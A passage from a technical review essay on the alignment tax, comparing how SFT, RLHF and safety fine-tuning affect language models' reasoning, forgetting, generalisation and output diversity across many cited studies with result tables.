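| SFT on the starting model's own correct answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

On two of the three tasks, training on the model's own text did at least as much damage as training on text from a much larger model, which unfamiliar data alone can't explain. SFT probably overshot its target. After SFT on its own MMLU answers, the model was 39.3 nats from where it started, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. As a model changes, the answers it wrote at the beginning stop being typical of it, and repeated training on them can push it towards their peculiarities. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

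Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked much better. In tests on two Qwen models, Chen and colleagues found that SFT with refreshed answers was at least about as accurate as ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting. The view therefore needs correcting, because the data should be familiar to the model as it is now, not only as it was before training. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

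Later work has also weakened the claim that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' results, the correlation was only 0.52 across the models, methods and tasks for which they report KL divergence. For one Qwen model trained on MMLU, SFT on its own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 nats and lowered performance elsewhere by 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 nats and lowered it by 11.9 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each model and task.

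Exceptions are likely because the KL divergence on chemistry questions measures only how much the model's chemistry answers have changed, and its translations may have changed much more or much less. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that staying close to the old model on old tasks limits forgetting, and argues that staying close on the new task does so only if the new data resembles the old.

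Models trained by reinforcement learning can also forget a great deal. *CFA* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model by reinforcement learning without a penalty. The score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by only 1.2% after training on navigation, but by between 25.0% and 38.9% after training on medical questions or puzzles. InstructGPT's results are also hard to explain on this view, because plain RLHF trains on the model's own responses and yet lowered its reading scores.

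Theoretical work suggests when this might happen. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model's outputs as a mixture of old and new behaviour. If the two are far enough apart, reinforcement learning barely changes the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues simulated a similar mixture and found the same protection, but it was weaker when the model's first attempts at the new task were far from the target. An aligned assistant may behave very differently from its base model, so RLHF could well start further from its target than training on a few chemistry questions does.

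### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

For safety training, the most direct test of the view is *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues. They used s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each:

- DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues also used
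- STAR-1, with several paragraphs of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that refer to written safety policies
- R1-ACT, with reasoning that sets out the request, judges whether it is harmful, and then either stops or works out an answer

For each dataset, they trained one model on the original examples and another on rewritten ones. They prompted s1.1-7B to paraphrase each example's reasoning, then its answer. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. Both models received five passes of SFT on all their weights, with the same settings.

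In the table, the reasoning score is the average accuracy on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
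| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the data recovered 30.2 points of reasoning with DirectRefusal and 21.2 with R1-ACT, with little or no loss in average safety. The R1-ACT comparison is especially well controlled because the two models were equally safe on all three test sets. With DirectRefusal, safety fell from 98.8% to 91.2% on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests. However, on a fourth test, BeaverTails, the R1-ACT models answered about 40% of the prompts harmfully with either version of the data.

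The benefit also appeared in the larger s1.1-32B. DirectRefusal reduced its average score on a slightly different set of reasoning tests from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version reduced it only to 60.1%. Average safety was 97.0% with the original data and 93.9% with the rewritten data.

Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments on the smaller model, varying the amount of unfamiliar text. In the first, they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The trend is strong, but a model trained on 600 original examples scored 16.4% in the first experiment and 29.0% in the second, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the gap. Given a difference of that size, STAR-1's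 gain of 3.4 points looks unreliable.

Xie and colleagues take it as support for their explanation that accuracy rose and fell with similarity to the starting model. However, they measured similarity by comparing the two models' answers to mathematics problems. A model that has stopped reasoning properly will give answers that are both wrong and unlike the starting model's, whatever the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it uses only the new task.

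### What else the rewriting changes

Rewriting can alter the substance of an example as well as its style. In a DirectRefusal example about selling marijuana online, the rewritten refusal adds suggestions for legal products to sell. A STAR-1 example changes from rambling first-person reasoning into a short note with a decision and a plan for the response. The rewrite of a harmless R1-ACT example omits the explicit judgement that the request is not harmful. Any of these changes might affect how the model reasons after training.

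Greater variety may also explain some of the improvement with DirectRefusal. Its original examples all contain exactly the same reasoning, so a model can learn to produce that one sentence in response to anything. Sampling a rewrite for each example probably made the reasoning more varied. Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal and least with STAR-1, whose reasoning was already long and specific to each request. Having an unrelated model rewrite the same examples would be a useful control, because it would add variety without making the text more familiar to s1.1-7B.

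The three s1.1-7B models that had all their weights trained on rewritten data also remained 9 to 16 points below the starting model. Supporters of the view could answer that the rewritten text was only partly familiar, since its content still came from elsewhere, and that a fixed dataset becomes less typical of the model's output as training goes on. Chen and colleagues' results make that answer reasonable, but safety training may also cause some loss by itself. No such loss appeared when Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The resulting model's average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting model's, and its average safety was 98.7%.

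In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating these explanations. They applied three kinds of safety training to five reasoning models, drawing the requests from the same dataset and training all the weights. One version of each model imitated a 70-billion-parameter model. Another used Lee and colleagues' method, in which the starting model writes safe responses after an instruction to refuse, then learns to imitate them without the instruction. The third wrote new responses throughout training, and at each token, training moved its probabilities towards those of a frozen copy of the model that was given an instruction to refuse.

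Averaged over the five models, the results were as follows. The safety score penalises over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

| Safety training | Reasoning and coding | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| Imitating a larger model | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Imitating its own fixed responses | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| Learning on new responses throughout | 67.9 | 89.7 |

Switching to the model's own fixed responses greatly improved safety but recovered only one point of reasoning. Two of the five models reasoned slightly better after imitating the larger model than after training on their own fixed responses, but they were less safe. Most of the recovery came with the method that kept generating new responses. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding, but the method also differs in other ways. It gives the model a target for every token, and Fu and colleagues selected its refusal instruction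 from 30 candidates for how often it turned unsafe responses into safe ones.

They also suggest why imitation wastes effort. When they compared a model with and without an instruction to refuse, the largest differences came in the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about thirty. SFT weights every token in the response equally, though most have little to do with whether the model refuses.

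Unfamiliar data does not always cause a large loss. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the original DirectRefusal data with LoRA. The average reasoning score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 64.87 to 63.98, and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 74.47 to 74.29. By contrast, s1.1-7B lost 39 points when Xie and colleagues trained all its weights on the same dataset. But the models trained with LoRA also learned less about safety. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 38.54% of the requests in one harmful set, down from 52.66%, and it refused 61.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

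### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers conclude more broadly that SFT makes models memorise while reinforcement learning makes them generalise. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that poor training data causes much of this difference. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on a card game in which players combine numbers to make 24.

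After ordinary SFT on Sokoban, Qwen solved 98% of familiar puzzles. When the instructions renamed the moves, for example with "1" for up and "2" for down, it solved none. Qwen could still solve the puzzles. When the prompt used the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time, because it ignored the instructions and kept using the old names. Every training example had used the same four names, so the model had never needed to read that part of the prompt.

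Lin, Sang and colleagues then gave the moves random names in each training example. Qwen's success with unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%. The random names did not help with harder puzzles, but adding written reasoning to the examples did. On large grids with two boxes, Qwen solved 19% after ordinary SFT, 40% after SFT with varied names and reasoning, and 10% after reinforcement learning. Across both games, SFT with varied prompts and reasoning did better than reinforcement learning on every test but one. On card problems with five cards instead of four, Llama scored 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

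However, the reinforcement-learning models were not a very strong baseline. On the familiar Sokoban puzzles, Llama reached only 43% with reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after the best SFT. SFT also benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because its reasoning examples came from a different model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on each game.

The origin of those examples matters for the unfamiliar-data view because neither Qwen2.5 nor Llama had written them, yet both models generalised well from them. But the tests covered only new versions of the two games, not older abilities such as general knowledge or coding. A model could therefore pass every test and still have forgotten as much as the SFT models in *RL's Razor*.

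## The view that alignment costs large models little and can help them generalise

Some researchers doubt that alignment training generally impairs models. They argue that the reported losses come from small models or crude training methods, and that a large model keeps almost all its abilities if developers train it well. It may even improve on tasks outside the training data, because nearly every task requires the model to work out what the user wants. In the earlier calculation, the gradients for alignment and general ability would mostly point the same way, so a step that improved one would improve the other.

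### Instruction tuning and unseen tasks

Early evidence for this view came from Google's *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The researchers rewrote 62 public datasets as plain instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence, and fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on them to produce FLAN. To test FLAN on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and left out every dataset of the type being tested. For example, the version tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another had not been fine-tuned on any dataset for that task.

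FLAN did substantially better than its base model on most of these unseen tasks when the prompt contained no solved examples. It also beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on more types of task generally raised its scores on unseen ones. A version trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse.

Wei and colleagues then repeated the training on models of five sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it in those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, while a large model might have enough left to apply what it learned to new tasks.

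Much of FLAN's advantage probably came from understanding the request. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the base model often came close to the scores FLAN achieved without examples. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does. FLAN's training data consisted of ordinary language tasks, so the results are only weak evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

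### RLHF in large models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes, using human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. They then compared each model with its base version on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA.

Without solved examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the small models' average score but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With solved examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF compromises the abilities of large models and concluded that the answer is "an almost-categorical no". They also warned that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

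RLHF on ordinary conversations even improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code. Bai and colleagues think this happened because the models became better at following instructions in general. To explain why size matters, they cite earlier research in which larger networks were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting.

Their reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so the two goals do conflict. But larger reward models trained on both kinds of data judged both more accurately, and their accuracy depended less on the exact mixture. A larger network may be better at distinguishing when each goal applies.

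The results with solved examples are probably the better guide to what the models knew, since the examples show a base model what kind of answer the test expects. They suggest that RLHF did almost no harm to the large models' performance on these tests but also added little knowledge. The improvement without examples shows that the models had become easier to use, which is valuable in itself.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those for InstructGPT, where plain RLHF sharply lowered the largest model's reading scores even when the prompt included solved examples. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. InstructGPT lost much less on HellaSwag, which is multiple-choice, than on tests that require a written answer. Most of Anthropic's tests were also multiple-choice, and the large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer.

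OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later gave a similar comparison for a much stronger model. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. The prompts for both versions contained solved examples with explanations, so the base model had the same help with the format.

Scores on individual exams moved in both directions. GPT-4 fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT Math and rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. These changes amount to three fewer correct answers out of 58 and four more out of 40, so they may be due to chance. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on questions that need a written answer, so its average leaves out the kind of test on which InstructGPT had lost most.

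### RLHF and SFT on unfamiliar inputs

None of these studies separates the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, mainly using the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open base model. They studied summarisation and instruction following.

For summarisation, the study first used SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. It then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used that model for RLHF. For instruction following, it used existing SFT and RLHF versions of the same LLaMA model from the AlpacaFarm project. It also tested a third method, best-of-16, which generates 16 responses with the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model.

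They tested each model on inputs like those in its training data and on inputs that differed from them.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail |
| Following instructions | New instructions, generated in the same way as the training data | AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from other public datasets |
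| Following instructions | The same | Sequential Instructions, a set of requests with several connected steps |

GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer, and a model's score was the percentage of comparisons it won. RLHF scored higher than SFT on every set, familiar or unfamiliar. Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarising but not at following instructions.

A model may score higher on unfamiliar inputs because it generalises better or simply because it is better at the task. Kirk and colleagues therefore also calculated the generalisation gap, the score on familiar inputs minus the score on unfamiliar ones. If one model falls from 50% to 30% and another from 40% to 20%, the first is better on both sets, but both have a gap of 20 points.

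By this measure, RLHF had a clear advantage only on Sequential Instructions, the harder of the two instruction sets. RLHF and SFT had similar gaps on news articles and on AlpacaEval. In direct comparisons with the SFT model, though, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues call the evidence mixed once they account for performance on familiar inputs.

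The result for news articles also depends on GPT-4's judgement. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The check gives no evidence that people would also rate the RLHF model higher, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

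Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarising experiment with five OPT models, another open family, ranging from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained on one part of the Reddit data and tested on the rest, in three ways:

- from shorter posts to longer ones
- from posts with more negative sentiment to posts with more positive sentiment
- from a forum about relationships to other forums

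As the models grew, the generalisation gap shrank more clearly with RLHF than with SFT. This supports the idea that size helps, although even the largest OPT model was smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that got worse at unseen tasks in Google's experiment.

RLHF also made the summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of the same post and calculated the proportion of distinct word sequences, correcting for length. The largest OPT model averaged 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06, so the RLHF model was writing almost the same summary every time. A diversity measure based on meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

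The largest OPT model's summaries of different posts remained about as varied as before, but LLaMA's became slightly less varied. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries both worse and less varied. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety on the instruction task, possibly because their measures work best on short texts. Other studies have also found a loss of variety.

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, which is the main limitation of their study for the dispute about the alignment tax. They also tested the models only on the tasks they were trained for. Their results are a reason to prefer RLHF to SFT when inputs will be unfamiliar, but an RLHF model could outperform the SFT model in every comparison and still be worse than the base model at translation or arithmetic.

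### A recent developer's report

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA made a more recent and more detailed comparison in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen3 base models and published the scores after each stage. SFT came first, followed by RLHF, then reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, and then on mathematics and programming.

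The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's scores after the first three stages. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and ArenaHard measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's responses to a reference model's.

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After training on checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.0 | 77.7 | 76.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.3 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
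| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 |
| IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 |

The improvement in programming is strong evidence for the view, because Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. They think the scores rose because RLHF made the models' reasoning less wordy and repetitive. Their tests capped responses at 64,000 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from the models finishing more answers within the limit.

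RLHF also lowered the IFEval score, by 13.6 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and by almost 21 in the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to responses people like, which can conflict with following an instruction exactly. The next stage, training on checkable instructions, more than made up for this loss but reduced the ArenaHard score by two to four points. When they put this stage before RLHF in one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the results were much worse.

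Wang and colleagues also found that RLHF could harm performance in mathematics. When they included mathematics prompts in the RLHF data in an early experiment, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%. They suspected that the reward model scored mathematical answers less reliably than a checking program would, so they removed those prompts.

They argue that reinforcement learning resists catastrophic forgetting, partly because the model keeps practising on its own responses, but they expect forgetting when two training stages reward conflicting behaviour on similar prompts. Safety training can easily create this conflict, because a harmful request may closely resemble a harmless one that the model should answer.

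The report can't show how much safety training reduced these models' performance. Wang and colleagues put safety examples in the SFT data, so the table's first column already includes any loss they caused. Their tables for these stages also contain no safety test, so readers can't tell whether the models became more or less safe as their other scores rose.

### Effort to reach a safety target

Canale's scaling study, released in October 2026, covers a much wider range of model sizes, but it measures how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target rather than how much ability it loses. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the plan and analysis code before seeing the results.

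The main experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, Canale counted the training examples needed to reduce an unwanted behaviour to a set rate:

- choosing false answers to factual questions, at most 10% of the time
- choosing answers that express risky dispositions, such as seeking power, at most 5% of the time
- agreeing with an opinion that the user has just stated (sycophancy), at most 55% of the time, where 50% is the reference level

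Larger models needed fewer examples to correct the first two behaviours. For risky dispositions, the number of examples fell roughly as N^−0.52, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needed about 30% as many examples. Each example takes about ten times as much computation in the larger model, so the total computation still roughly tripled. Canale describes this as a benefit of scaling because computation grew more slowly than model size.

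For false answers, the total computation hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). But the larger models had less to correct, since the rate of false answers before training fell from 53% in the smallest to 12% in the largest. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, but the uncertainty was too large to say whether scaling helped. The result for sycophancy was also inconclusive. For both false answers and risky dispositions, the advantage of size seemed to fade among the largest models.

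The study measured lost ability only as a safeguard. A model met the target only if its accuracy on 500 MMLU questions fell by no more than two points. Only the smallest model lost ability during the corrections, and it met the target in one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions. This is consistent with alignment reducing ability more in small models.

But it is weak evidence about large ones. Each run ended soon after the model reached its target and trained only a small set of added weights, which would limit any damage. A loss like the one NVIDIA saw on IFEval would also not show up on MMLU. Canale dropped jailbreaks from the study before registering it, so none of the training taught the models to refuse harmful requests.

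### What a comparison before and after can hide

Comparing a model only at the start and end of alignment can hide large losses in between. One of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models scored 70.8 on IFEval after SFT, 50.1 after RLHF and 90.2 at the end of training. The first and last scores show a 19-point gain but not the 21-point drop after RLHF. The averages for GPT-4 and Anthropic's models could likewise hide a loss from safety training behind gains from learning to follow instructions.

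To isolate the effect of safety training on a large model's abilities, a developer would need to train two copies in the same way, leaving the safety data out of one, and compare them. Bai and colleagues did train some models for helpfulness alone, but their main comparison of abilities is between base models and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained for both could outperform the base models even if they were substantially less capable than they would have been without the harmlessness data.

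In studies that isolated safety training, size has not always protected the model, and the training method can evidently matter more. Huang and colleagues found that training on short refusals wiped out the GPQA gains of 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. These were more than twice as large as the smaller of the two models that improved in Anthropic's experiment. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model lost almost no reasoning ability when they used LoRA on the same refusals, although it ended up much less safe.

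The model size at which alignment stops hurting performance also varies between studies. Google's 8-billion-parameter model got worse at unseen tasks in 2021, while NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models improved on nearly every test after RLHF in 2025. Parameter count can't explain this difference because it was the same in both studies, which used different base models, data and methods. Canale notes that most related studies of scale compare only two to five sizes or mix model families, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from other differences.

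Outside researchers can't settle the question for the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions. Researchers have to rely on what the companies publish, and for GPT-4 the published comparison between the base and aligned versions consists of multiple-choice results from 2023. Open models are easier to study when the developer releases the model from every training stage, as with the OLMo-3 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested.

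Published results also tend to come from training that developers have already adjusted to avoid losing capability. NVIDIA removed the mathematics prompts after seeing scores fall, much as OpenAI had added pretraining data for InstructGPT. A finished model may therefore show almost no alignment tax because of such adjustments. This supports the claim that a capable developer can keep the tax small, but not that a simple recipe will do so.

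## The view that the main loss is variety, not accuracy

Some researchers think alignment fine-tuning does the most harm by making a model's responses less varied. The model may choose the right answer as often as before but become less useful because it gives nearly the same response every time. Most benchmarks accept one answer per question, so a model that concentrates on its best guess is not penalised and often scores higher. The loss appears in tasks that need the full range of what people might write or do, such as brainstorming or simulating survey respondents.

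*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions a well-known sign of lost variety, that users could get only a handful of jokes out of ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model wrote almost the same summary 16 times. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 questions to the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, ten times each. The base model gave an average of 9.26 different answers per question and the aligned model 3.58. The test compared answers by the word pairs they shared, so some of the base model's variety may be only in its wording.

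### How rewards narrow a model's answers

RLHF looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, π(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The model that does this best is

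π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula as r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z and substitute it into the first line. The terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* also gives:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

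Suppose someone asks for a random digit and the starting model gives each digit a probability of 10%. The reward model scores "7" one unit higher than the other digits, perhaps because people think it looks more random. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of "7" by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, so its new probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 9), or 45%.

| β | Probability of "7" | Probability of each other digit |
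|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.1% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.005% |

The reward for "7" is the same in every row. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a β of 0.001, they say, effectively one answer remains.

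Without a KL penalty, even the slightest preference in the reward is enough to cause collapse. If "7" earns 0.01 more than the other digits, any probability on another digit lowers the average reward, so the best model always answers "7". With a penalty of β = 0.25, the same preference would raise the probability of "7" only from 10% to 10.4%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

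The penalty doesn't make rare answers more common either. If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a good answer that the starting model seldom gave stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of such answers to correct this, and reported more variety with no loss of quality.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) is the broadest comparison of base and aligned models on tasks that need unpredictability. It compares the Llama-3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four aligned versions of each. One is Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Tulu, an open training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

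They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, although "7" was already the most common. The aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread on a chi-squared measure. Llama-Instruct answered "7" most of the time. Every 70-billion-parameter version gave less even answers than its smaller counterpart.

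When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, all the models used the numbers more evenly, and three of the four large aligned models did better than their base model. But the aligned models achieved this by avoiding repeats. In truly random sequences of this kind, three repeats is the most common result, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every aligned model most often produced none.

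They then had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and played the move that beats the most likely one. They also tested hide and seek, in which the program searched the hiding place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
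|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every test, though none came close to random play at rock paper scissors. The aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people do. An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so these scores exaggerate how badly the models would do against a person.

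West and Potts asked three of the larger models for four-line poems on everyday topics. Crowdworkers compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank 15 poems on each topic, five from each model. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Llama-Instruct's five poems about sleep all began with "Softly".

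Four topics is a small sample. Picking the single best poem also favours a model whose poems vary in quality, because that model is more likely to write both the best poem and the worst. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15.

Llama versions that scored higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a standard set of benchmarks, tended to score lower on the random-number and game tasks. West and Potts suggest there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two sets of skills. But the correlation is based on ten related models and largely reflects the difference between base and aligned ones, so it can't show that gaining benchmark points makes a model predictable.

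### Variety lost before any reward

The reward formula can't be the whole explanation. SFT uses no reward, yet in hide and seek it accounted for a drop of 52 points in the smaller Llama model and 45 in the larger.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model through training by generating 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measuring how much they differed in meaning. The "Think" version, a reasoning model, lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT on examples from only two other models. The "Instruct" version, whose SFT data came from more sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% of the original variety during DPO. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that outputs were very similar immediately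 after SFT.

OLMo-3 versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though their training had no KL penalty. This result can differ from the digit example because the formula describes where training would end if it continued until nothing could improve, and a real run stops much earlier. These models also improved much less than the Think version, scoring between 50% and 61% on GSM8K compared with its 93%.

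### Predicting what people do

A model that reproduces the range of human behaviour should be good at predicting what people will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. The title contrasts theories of how people should act with accounts of how they do.

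The main test covered 10,050 decisions by people in games lasting several rounds. In bargaining, a player accepted or rejected a split of some money. In persuasion, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's message about a product. In negotiation, a player responded to a price. The remaining games were repeated matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and a table sets their payoffs; the best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the game so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. They counted as better the model in each pair whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices.

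| Human decisions | Pairs where the base model predicted better | Pairs where the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The aligned models did better in the last two rows, which come from separate datasets that Shapira and colleagues chose because no history builds up between players. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, but fell behind from the second round onwards. In bargaining, they led 61 to 32 in the first round and trailed 82 to 4 after that.

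Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of. This helps when people act much as textbook theory recommends, as they often do in a single simple choice, but hurts once they start to retaliate or build a reputation. In the formula, retaliation earns a low reward, so its probability shrinks even though people often retaliate. Forgetting alone would not explain this well, because it should also have made the aligned models worse at one-off games.

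The tally of 213 to 22 in the repeated games is weaker evidence than it appears, because Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons and related models tend to succeed and fail together. Another limitation is that the people were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. Even so, the base models led in every family, and in bargaining their advantage was greater among models with at least 14 billion parameters than among those with fewer than 3 billion. This is some evidence against the view that alignment does little harm to large models.

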